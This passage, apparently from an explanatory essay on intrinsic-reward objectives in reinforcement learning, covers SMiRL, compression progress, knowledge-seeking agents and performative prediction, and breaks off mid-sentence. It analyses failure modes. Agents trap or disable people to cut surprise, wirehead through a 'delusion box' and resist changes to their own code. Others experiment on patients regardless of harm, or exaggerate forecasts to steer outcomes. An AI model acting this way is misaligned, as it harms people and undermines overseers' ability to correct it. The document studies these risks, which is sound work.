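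Their version of *Tetris* has a board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces made of three squares. For each cell, the agent tracks the fraction of past steps on which a block filled it. If a cell was filled on one step in ten, finding it empty gives 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it filled gives 3.3 bits. The reward is the negative of the total surprise over the board, so the agent scores best if the board keeps looking the same. New pieces keep arriving, and the agent stops them piling up by completing rows, which then vanish.

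This reward penalises change even when the change is regular. If a lamp always alternates between red and green, someone who has just seen red can be certain that green comes next. SMiRL's distribution records only how often each colour has appeared, so it gives each a probability of one half, and the lamp reduces the reward by 1 bit at every step.

Berseth and colleagues argue that common test environments are unrealistically calm. In the real world, weather and other agents disrupt a robot's surroundings whether or not it acts, so it needs skill to keep them predictable. The researchers therefore chose tasks with similar disruptions. In *Tetris*, the SMiRL agent eventually played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained on the true objective. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell. In two VizDoom games, the SMiRL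 agent learned to dodge fireballs. One simulated humanoid started out sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself at the edge. Another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it, whereas agents rewarded for novelty jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

They also measured how disruptive each environment was by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The table shows the entropy for an agent with random network distillation and for SMiRL, minus the entropy for an agent that acts at random. A negative number means that the states varied less than they did for the random agent.

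| Game | Novelty seeker | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| *DefendTheLine* (VizDoom) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| *TakeCover* (VizDoom) | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| *Gravitar* (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 |

In the first three games, seeking novelty adds almost nothing to the disorder a random agent already encounters, while avoiding surprise removes a lot of it. The reverse is true in *Berzerk*. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, and they say it may trivially find a calm policy in static environments.

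*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it in two small worlds. In the first, butterflies move about at random. The minimising agent catches them, because a caught butterfly no longer changes the scene, while the maximising agent avoids them. The second is a maze where only the agent moves. There the minimising agent stands still, and the maximising agent finds the exit.

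Even in a disruptive game, an agent can sometimes keep entropy low by ending the game quickly. In VizDoom, SMiRL agents learned to get themselves killed as soon as possible because dying returned them to a familiar starting position. Curious agents avoid death for the same reason. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, they found that an agent could end the game quickly by stacking pieces in one tower. They changed the rules so that a loss cleared the board but didn't end the episode, and the lost game stayed in the agent's record. The impressive play in these games therefore depends partly on the designers' changes. With fixed-length episodes, the humanoid still fell less often on the cliff and the pedestal, but it had difficulty on a treadmill.

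Predictable states can also be hard to reach. In *HauntedHouse*, enemies chase the agent but can't follow it into a safe room at the far end of the map. The doors on the way are in different places each time, so going there brings more surprise at first and much less later. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, the agent learned to search for the doors.

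In an experiment that bears directly on the dark-room debate, Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's record with a picture of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard, before an episode of *Tetris*. The agent then arranged its blocks to imitate the pattern. They changed nothing else in the method, so they gave the agent a goal just by choosing what it would find familiar. They also note that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which observations it receives. A designer's preferences can therefore also affect its behaviour through the choice of observations.

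SMiRL can also help when added to an ordinary reward. When Berseth and colleagues combined the two, a humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL, with a weight of about 0.12, to the reward of an agent in an energy simulation, and energy use became steadier. In such cases the task reward gives the agent a reason not to sit idle. Berseth and colleagues suggest that a penalty for surprise might counteract a badly specified reward by discouraging behaviour unlike anything the designer had in mind, but such a penalty would also discourage good behaviour that is unusual.

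### When looking away no longer helps

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can make its observations predictable by facing a wall. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this option by giving the agent a model of things it can't currently see. In their example, a goat wanders out of view. An agent that minimises the entropy of its next observation can ignore the goat. An agent that minimises uncertainty about the world has to find the goat, but then only needs to watch it. An agent that is also rewarded for keeping the world the same has a reason to build a fence.

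A small calculation shows why. Suppose a particle moves at random among 16 cells and over time visits them equally often. The agent has a belief $q_t$ about where the particle is at each step, and $\bar q$ is the average of those beliefs over the episode. The entropy of the average belief is the agent's typical uncertainty plus the average divergence of its beliefs from $\bar q$:

| What the agent does | Typical uncertainty | Divergence from $\bar q$ | Entropy of $\bar q$ |
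|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Follows the particle with its eyes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rhinehart and colleagues set out to minimise the last column, which reaches zero only if the agent stops the particle. Their main reward, however, is $-D(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$, which corresponds to the middle column. It gives the agent some credit for being uncertain, which they say encourages exploration. By the arithmetic above, an agent that never looked would score as well as one that stopped the particle. Their agents did not remain ignorant in the experiments, but the formula alone does not rule that out. A second reward, which they call niche creation, averages the negative of the last column. It gives no credit for uncertainty, so stopping the particle scores higher than never looking.

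The agent also can't control what its model leaves out. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to collect data wherever an ensemble of models disagreed, and used that data to improve the agent's model of the world.

They tested the rewards in three kinds of simulated environment. The first is a grid, and in its larger version the agent sees 5 by 5 cells at a time out of 15 by 15. This version has two rooms, one empty and one with five moving particles that the agent can freeze permanently by tagging them. In the second, the agent stands in the middle of an arena in VizDoom and can turn and shoot at approaching monsters. In the third, the agent shares a large 3D room with a bouncing box, which the agent can freeze or pin against a wall. They trained each method three times, for 5 million steps each time, and ran 50 test episodes per training run.

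The agents with the main reward found and froze the particles, froze the box and shot the monsters, without any specific reward for doing so. Rhinehart and colleagues report nearly expert performance in several of the environments. An agent that applied SMiRL to its observations tended to hide. An agent rewarded for information gain found and watched the moving things but did not interfere. When information gain was combined with niche creation, the agent tended to pin the box against the wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this remaining movement gave the agent some information.

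In the arena, the agent with niche creation alone instead shot the monsters it could see at the start, then alternated between turning left and right, which kept its view on the area it had just cleared. This created the equivalent of a dark room, which the arena had lacked.

### Seeking surprise and avoiding it

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) has two policies take turns controlling one body, each for a fixed number of steps. The Control policy receives the logarithm of the probability of what it observes as its reward, much as in SMiRL, and the Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward on the next turn. Explore gains nothing from a noisy television if Control can walk away from it, so Explore has to find places that Control can't yet make predictable.

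They prove that this game leads the agent to explore, meaning that it gets within $T$ steps of every state, where $T$ is the length of Control's turn. The proof assumes that from every state there is a dark room exactly $T$ steps away, and that the agent can reliably get there and back. A dark room here is a state whose observations are at least as predictable as those of any other state. Without these assumptions, Explore might find a noisy room with no way out, and it could then win every later turn by taking the agent there once.

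In mazes with four rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights, the combined agent visited every room during training, while SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. Explore and Control also learned to interfere with each other. Control first learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to go back to the noise, and Control then learned to lock the door.

Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without giving them the score, and their own method got the best results in three. SMiRL did best in the fourth, *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road. They explain that low entropy in this game goes with not being hit by cars. But when Hugessen and colleagues tested a surprise minimiser in *Freeway*, it scored zero, the same score a chicken would get by never leaving the kerb. Differences in training may explain the disagreement, but it suggests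 that whether surprise minimisation is useful can depend on fairly small details.

Hugessen and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains one agent in two sets of skills, one for raising surprise and one for lowering it, and alternates between them on a fixed schedule. Their own agent chooses which to do at the start of each episode. It first measures the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ that a random agent experiences. After an episode with entropy $H$, it scores its choice by

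$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|,$$

and it favours whichever choice has scored better, while still trying the other now and then. The idea is that an agent with control over its surroundings should be able to move entropy a long way from the random level, in one direction or the other.

The agent chose to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in *Tetris*, and did well in both. On a large map with few butterflies, it minimised surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small map, it maximised surprise and avoided them. A random agent catches most of the butterflies on the small map, so catching them changed entropy no more than avoiding them did. In simplified versions of *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, a random agent and one trained on the game's score experienced similar entropy, so maximising $f$ could not lead the agent to good play.

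The score measures the size of the agent's effect, whether or not anyone wants it. It also somewhat favours disorder. When states are discrete, entropy can't fall below zero, so reducing it can never score more than 1. Doubling it scores 1, and tripling it scores 2.

### Which randomness is worth removing

An agent that minimises surprise has a reason to remove anything that keeps changing, if its model includes that thing and stopping it leads to less surprise than avoiding it. In the experiments, agents froze particles, trapped a box, caught butterflies and shot monsters, and one half of an agent locked a door against the other half. All the experiments were simulated, and the designers had given the agents an action that could stop the changes. None of the studies tested an agent around animals or people.

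Rhinehart and colleagues infer that if several robots with such an objective shared a space, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because that would end its uncertainty about them. They write that without safeguards, a robot among living things may likewise learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimates that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more.

The inference follows from the formula, however likely or unlikely the outcome is in practice. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, and a robot with SMiRL's reward always detects which one. Her movements reduce the robot's reward by 3 bits at every step. If she moves out, or if somebody locks her in one room, this penalty falls to zero, and the reward is the same either way. Keeping to a strict timetable would not help her, since SMiRL penalises regular change too. The robot might still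 get more reward with her there if she repaired the roof and so prevented storms from reducing its reward by more than 3 bits a step. It would then have a reason to let her reach the roof, but none to let her go anywhere else.

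## Rewarding learning: compression progress and information gain

An agent that has watched a noisy television or a dark room for long enough has nothing left to learn from it. This suggests rewarding the agent for learning, so that it gets no reward for what it can already predict or for what it will never predict. Researchers have defined this reward precisely in two ways. Compression progress is the amount by which the agent shortens its description of past data, and information gain is the change in its beliefs.

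### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Any regularity helps, because an event that a model forecasts with probability $q$ takes only about $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode. Let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits it takes to reproduce the history $h$ with the compressor $p$, including the length of the compressor itself. When the agent replaces its old compressor $p_t$ with a new one, $p_{t+1}$, its reward is the saving:

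$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is everything the agent has observed up to step $t+1$. Both compressors encode the same history, so the agent gets no reward merely for receiving new data.

Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green 1,000 times. A compressor that treats each flash as a coin toss needs 1,000 bits to record the sequence. One that uses the alternation needs perhaps 30, for the rule, the starting colour and the number of flashes. The reward for discovering the rule is the saving of about 970 bits, and after that the lamp gives no more reward. If coin tosses set the colour instead, there is never any reward, because the sequence takes 1,000 bits before and after any amount of study. Schmidhuber calls both darkness and white noise boring because an observer can't learn to compress either one further, and he rejects Shannon's measure as an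 account of true surprise.

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and interesting while the encoding is still getting shorter. He applies this to much of human life. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that compresses the record of every falling apple, and general relativity compresses it further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. On this account, a listener should avoid both the song she has just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange to her, and pick one with a new pattern she can learn quickly. He explains jokes as unexpected links that shorten the description of familiar things, and he remembers grinning whenever he got better at juggling three balls.

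Much of the evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledges. He suggests experiments in which people would rate their enjoyment while their predictions improve. Until someone can measure a listener's compressor, a defender of the theory can claim that any popular song has the right amount of learnable pattern.

As an objective for a machine, the formula is easier to assess. Add up the rewards over a lifetime of $T$ steps, and suppose that an empty history costs nothing. The terms then rearrange into

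$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[C(p_{t-1}, h_t) - C(p_{t-1}, h_{t-1})\bigr] - C(p_T, h_T).$$

The bracket is the code length of each observation when it arrives, using the compressor the agent has at that moment. The last term is the code length of the whole history at the end. The agent therefore gets the most reward from data that look random when they arrive and later turn out to be simple. Records of the planets' positions before Newton were a little like this, and an encrypted message fits the description exactly for someone who gets the key later.

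### The encryption device

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber reportedly presented compression gain as the best and most moral objective for an AI, and gave science and art as examples of what it would motivate. In the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggested that the AI would instead build devices that generate random cryptographic keys, encrypt very regular streams of bits and then reveal the keys.

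Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. A good cipher stretches the key into a million bits that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. The agent finds no pattern and has to store all of them. Then the device displays the key, and the agent can replace the million bits with the key and a short program that runs the cipher. From the second round on it already has the program, so the costs per round are roughly these:

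| What the agent observes | Bits on arrival | Bits in the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros, as expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The key, then the encrypted zeros | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| The encrypted zeros, never the key | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The encrypted zeros, then the key | 1,000,256 | 256 | 1,000,000 |

The last three rows use the same device and differ only in when, if ever, the agent sees the key. The device can draw new keys for as long as it has power, whereas the agent can discover a law of nature only once. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second over a lifetime. At that rate, a round takes ten seconds, and an agent in front of the device receives a reward of 8.64 billion bits a day. If an agent can always fall back on storing its observations as they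 are, its lifetime reward can't exceed the number of bits it has taken in, and the device gives 99.97% of that limit.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, have since redefined interestingness as the progress an agent can expect in future, because the agent must decide what to study before it has done the work. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the amount of computation done since the last one, and found the same trend in experiments with three simple models of computation. They consider a new object most interesting when it lets the agent shorten its descriptions of what it has already stored. A scientific theory can do that, but so can a 256-bit key that arrives after the million encrypted bits it decrypts.

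### Which agents the device would pay

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a random seed of $n$ bits into $2^n$ bits that look random but are completely determined by the seed. If an agent has recorded this sequence and then sees the seed, its record can shrink from about $2^n$ bits to about $n$. Increasing $n$ makes the reward arbitrarily large, although most people would find the discovery very dull.

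Looks replies that this depends on whether the agent's measure of complexity includes computing time. If it doesn't, the agent can use a program that tries every seed until the output matches the beginning of the sequence, and then prints the rest. To single out the right seed, the program has to store about $n$ bits of the sequence, as many as the seed contains, so knowing the seed wouldn't shorten the agent's description. By the same reasoning, an agent with unlimited computation and a measure that ignores computing time would get no reward from Yudkowsky's device when the key appeared.

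Schmidhuber also suggests a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. By Looks's estimate, the seed then saves at most about $\log n$ bits. The stored bits and the seed again take up equal space, so only the running times matter. Trying every seed takes about $n2^n$ steps, but an agent with the seed still needs about $2^n$ steps to print a sequence of about $2^n$ bits, so the logarithms differ by only about $\log n$. Yudkowsky's device produces a much shorter stream for the length of its key. With the 256-bit key, the agent can print a million bits in about a million steps, while the search would take more than $2^{256}$ steps. The logarithms are about 20 and 264, so the reward for the key is roughly 240 bits instead of a million. However, the builder of the device can use longer keys. The reward for a key of $k$ bits is about $k$ bits, as long as the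 key is no more than half the length of the stream, so a 500,000-bit key to a million-bit stream would still bring a reward of about 500,000 bits.

These calculations assume that the agent could complete the search. For a 256-bit key, it would have to try up to $2^{256}$ possibilities, or about $10^{77}$. Looks concedes that Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents with limited resources, and such agents need a million bits to encode the stream until the key appears.

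An agent with a weaker compressor might get no reward from a cipher even when it has the key. Schmidhuber points out that a simple statistical learner can't find the rule behind the digits of $\pi$. But such an agent could still get reward from a simpler device. Suppose a machine repeats a random block of 1,000 bits, and the agent's neural network learns the block after 100 showings. The showings take 100,000 bits to encode as they arrive, but only 1,000 once the network has learned the block, so the agent gets a reward of 99,000 bits. The machine can then switch to a new block. A network that learned each block after two showings would get only 1,000 bits per block, so on data like these, slower learners get more reward.

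Another possible reply is that an agent can't surprise itself. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau says that nobody can fake knowledge by manipulating the environment, since an agent already knows whatever it would put there (interview in Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). This is true of a key the agent chooses, but not of one the device takes from thermal noise. In that case, the agent can know every detail of the mechanism and be sure that the next round will yield a million bits, but still be unable to predict any bit of the next stream. Similarly, a gambler who knows that a die is fair can't predict the next throw.

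Looks's own remedy is to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get zero weight, while books and pictures of faces would get more. Choosing those weights takes human judgement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an easier way to get that judgement, by asking a language model what people would find interesting. They accept that this has worked in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because what teaches a person something may not teach an AI anything. The human and AI standards would give different answers for the encryption device, and the human one would be better.

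### Agents that seek only knowledge

Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, so an agent cannot earn it just by shortening its record of the past. The theory starts from AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the reward with the goal of exploring the world as well as possible, so that the agent needs no teacher.

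Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the versions side by side. The agent has a list of hypotheses $\nu$, each with a weight $w_\nu$ that reflects how likely the agent thinks it is. Its forecast for an observation $e$ is the weighted average

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e).$$

The Shannon agent's utility is the surprisal of what it sees, $-\log_2 \xi(e)$. The KL agent's utility is the fall in the entropy of its weights, $H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})$, which on average equals the information gain defined earlier. The expected utilities differ by one term:

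$$H(\xi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu) + \sum_\nu w_\nu\, D(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

This is the same split as for the machine with the alarm. The Shannon agent's expected reward is the total, including the noise in the first sum, while the KL agent's is only the last sum.

Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and both agents consider these equally likely. They give heads a probability of 0.75, so the Shannon agent expects a reward of 0.811 bits from the first toss. On average, 0.5 bits of this is noise, because a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy per toss and a two-headed coin has none. The KL agent expects only the other 0.311 bits. If the toss comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and neither agent has anything more to learn. The KL agent then expects no reward from further tosses, but the Shannon agent still expects 1 bit from each.

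According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the noise term is zero and the two definitions coincide if every hypothesis is deterministic. Orseau proved that his 2011 agent explores optimally in deterministic worlds. He told Muehlhauser that in stochastic ones it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. The thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) closely links the Shannon agent to Schmidhuber's curiosity, but white noise rewards the Shannon agent and not Schmidhuber's agent.

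Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the KL agent to deal with noise. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. A demonstration in a small grid world fits the theory. One tile near a corner produces random observations, and the Shannon agent stays with it while the KL agent explores the rest of the grid.

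The KL agent should also leave the encryption device alone. "This device draws keys at random and reveals them later" is a single hypothesis. Once the agent is almost certain of it, further streams and keys hardly change its weights, although they remain just as unpredictable. More generally, the agent's expected lifetime information gain is at most the entropy of its initial weights, so if that entropy is finite, no device can keep rewarding it at a steady rate.

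This protection depends on the list of hypotheses. If the list contains a separate deterministic world for every possible sequence of keys, each new key rules out most of the remaining worlds and earns 256 bits. The agent would earn the same amount from 256 coin tosses if it treated their results as fixed facts it had yet to discover. Finding the best plan also takes a lot of computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the amount grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so practical systems have to use substitutes such as disagreement among models.

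### The delusion box

An agent in the real world can often change what reaches its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with four idealised agents based on AIXI. They place a program called the delusion box between each agent and its surroundings, where it can alter the agent's observations. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it whenever it acts. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of their conclusions.

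| Agent | What earns utility | What the agent does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct forecasts of its observations | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Does not keep using it |

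The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box if it is sure enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. The agent will therefore use the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if it would get half the maximum reward without the box. This agent replaces only its reward signal, so it can still see its surroundings, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and can no longer see theirs.

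Suppose that 1,024 worlds are equally likely at first and that 256 of them contain a delusion box. The knowledge seeker's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total initial probability of the worlds that still fit its history $h$. Once it has found the box, 256 worlds remain and its utility is $-0.25$. Using the box to choose its own observations would rule out none of them, but observing its real surroundings can narrow them to the one true world and raise its utility to about $-0.001$. The prediction seeker has the opposite incentive. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining worlds, so it may make about ten mistakes in learning the true world but only about two in finding the box. It can then use the box to make its observations predictable and never make another mistake.

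Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. An agent that can give itself maximum reward could now lose that reward if its code is changed. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent's best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The knowledge seeker has no such endless supply of reward, and survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, but to keep learning, it too has to stop others from modifying it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI because it behaves as designed. This is an advantage over the other three agents, but people might still object to what it was designed to do and want to modify it.

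Agents that use the delusion box go wrong partly because their sensors are inside the world they can change. In 2012, Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. A robot that has to fill a cup then gains nothing from a picture of a full cup, because the cup in its model is still empty. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the model has to be accurate, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

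An accurate model would not solve the problem with the encryption device, because the agent's sensors work properly, it understands the device, and it really has compressed its history. The utility function causes the problem by scoring that history near the maximum. The agent's place in the world matters only because an agent unable to act would have to wait for someone else to build the device.

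### What a perfect seeker of information gain would disregard

Even a KL agent with a sound list of hypotheses and enough computing power to plan perfectly would value information regardless of its subject. In Washburn's example of the tank, it would check the serial number first. It could get more reward from cataloguing every pebble on a beach than from finding the cause of a disease.

The agent would also disregard what its experiments do to people. Suppose a drug will either cure a patient or kill her, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Giving her the drug earns 1 bit, whichever happens. Swapping "cure" and "kill" throughout the agent's hypotheses would leave every expected reward unchanged, because it only relabels the outcomes. If testing a tissue sample would settle the question equally well, the agent would have a reason to prefer the sample only if that were quicker or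 if it could learn more from the patient alive. Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids only traps that would limit its own learning. It would stay out of a room that it could never leave, but it would receive no penalty for locking someone else in, and it might earn reward by learning something from doing so.

The objective also gives the agent no reason to protect what it already understands. Once the agent has learned all it can about a forest, it loses no reward if the forest burns, and before then it may gain reward by finding out how the forest burns. If it works out that a bridge is about to collapse, it gets no reward for warning anyone, and a warning may take away its chance to watch the collapse.

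BayesExp, which Aslanides and colleagues also describe, makes more limited use of information gain. The agent has an ordinary reward, so its knowledge serves a purpose that somebody has specified. It seeks information only in bursts, when the expected gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. But during a burst it chooses experiments by information gain alone, so the patient with the untested drug is no safer during that time.

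## Rewarding accurate forecasts that change what they predict

An agent can make its world more predictable by freezing a particle or locking a door. A machine that only publishes forecasts can also change the world, because people act on its forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route. If many drivers follow it, the route becomes congested and the forecast becomes wrong. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses proposals for a machine that only makes forecasts, called an oracle AI, which could be safer than other designs because it does not pursue goals of its own. But since its forecasts can change outcomes, rewarding it for accuracy can also reward it for changing the world.

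### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points that depend on the forecast and on what then happens. The logarithmic score is minus the surprisal of the outcome, the same reward that SMiRL gives its agent. If an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average score is

$$S(p,q) = q\log_2 p + (1-q)\log_2(1-p) = -H(q) - D(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with chance $q$. If the forecast has no influence on the event, the entropy is fixed, so the forecaster does best by reporting $p = q$. For a 0.7 chance of rain, the honest forecast averages −0.88 bits and a forecast of 0.9 averages −1.10. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast always has a higher expected score than any other.

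Large language models train on the same score, applied to the next token. A model can't change training text that already exists, so it can only score better by forecasting better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption.

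### When the forecast moves the outcome

Economists asked in the 1950s what happens without that assumption. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, discusses their results and credits a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues with founding the present field. A prediction is performative if making it can change what it predicts. Write $f(p)$ for the true chance of the event once the forecaster has announced $p$. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if $f(p) = p$, so that it is still right after people have reacted to it. The expected score is now

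$$S(p, f(p)) = -H(f(p)) - D(f(p)\,\|\,p).$$

The forecast now affects both terms. The forecaster can raise its score by being more accurate, or by making the outcome easier to predict.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that a charity appeal will reach its target, and donors prefer to give to appeals that look likely to succeed. If the true chance of success is $f(p) = 0.5 + 0.6(p - 0.5)$, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises that chance by six.

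| Forecast | True chance | Entropy | Divergence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.958 | 0.021 | −0.979 |
| 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.080 | −0.960 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.778 | 0.273 | −1.051 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but announcing about 0.835 scores best, even though it overstates the appeal's chance of success by 13 percentage points. The forecaster loses 0.08 bits through inaccuracy and gains 0.12 bits because the outcome is less uncertain. A forecast of 0.165 gets the same score by discouraging donors, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer that the appeal succeeds.

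Oesterheld and colleagues give a more alarming example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run and depositors read the forecast. On the curve they chose to relate the forecast to the true chance of a run, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The logarithmic score is −0.97 bits at 0.6 and −0.47 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so among honest forecasts, a very likely run scores the same as a very unlikely one. If the AI may also exaggerate, its best forecast is about 0.97, which makes the true chance about 0.94 and scores −0.36. Its best score from reassuring depositors is lower, at −0.43, because depositors on this curve respond more strongly to forecasts near 0.9 than to forecasts near 0.1. A different curve could favour reassurance.

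### How often honesty loses

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), the post on which Oesterheld and colleagues based their paper, proves that every strictly proper rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike has this preference for extremes. Among self-consistent forecasts, such a rule gives higher scores to those with lower entropy. A rule that treats "yes" and "no" differently can favour one outcome, even if that makes the world less predictable.

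The post explains the dishonesty with a betting market. A trader holds shares that pay out if a candidate wins. Buying one more share at too high a price loses a little money, but if the higher price makes the candidate more likely to win, the trader's other shares gain value. The trader therefore keeps buying after the price has passed their own estimate of the candidate's chances, and the price no longer reflects that estimate.

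For the logarithmic score and a yes-or-no event, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\;p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the slope $f'(p)$ is the rate at which the true chance rises with the forecast. The right-hand side is zero only if the slope is zero or $p$ is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for every smooth strictly proper rule. If nature draws $f$ at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the probability that the best forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. Even at one half, honesty can lose. In the charity example it would be best if the slope were at most 0.5, but with a slope of 0.6 the forecaster gains by moving in either direction.

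The same equation gives a limit on the error. The factor after $f'(p)$ never exceeds about 0.22, so an influence with a slope of 0.25 can cause an error of up to about five percentage points. For example, if the self-consistent forecast is 0.70, the highest-scoring forecast is 0.77, which makes the true chance 0.72. With the quadratic score, another common strictly proper rule, the limit is about twice as high.

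Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear influences and found the best forecast for 948 of them. The straight-line distance between the list of announced probabilities and the list of true ones averaged 0.10. The influences were arbitrary, so this average is weak evidence about any actual forecaster, but it suggests that sizeable errors don't require a carefully chosen curve.

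The post warns that a machine that makes the world more predictable would be dangerous, because in the most predictable worlds people are more likely to be dead or controlled by a misaligned AI. It concedes that one yes-or-no forecast may not change much, but the effects of many could add up. The theorems also assume a forecaster that knows how people will react to its forecast and chooses the forecast accordingly. Training a model to be accurate doesn't necessarily produce such a forecaster.

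### Making the forecaster honest, or ignorant of its influence

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can bring the error as close to zero as the designer likes, if the slope of $f$ has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. By the formula in the post, if the error must stay within one percentage point and the slope may reach 0.6, a small misstatement near two thirds is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misstatement near one half. A human expert might stand to lose millions of dollars in one case and cents in the other, and an AI might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. The researchers prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can give the guarantee. When a yes-or-no event has several self-consistent forecasts, the exponential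 rules still favour the highest or the lowest.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only yes-or-no forecasts and particular forms of influence.

Forecasters can also compete. If two of them forecast the same event and each earns the difference between their scores, the first earns on average

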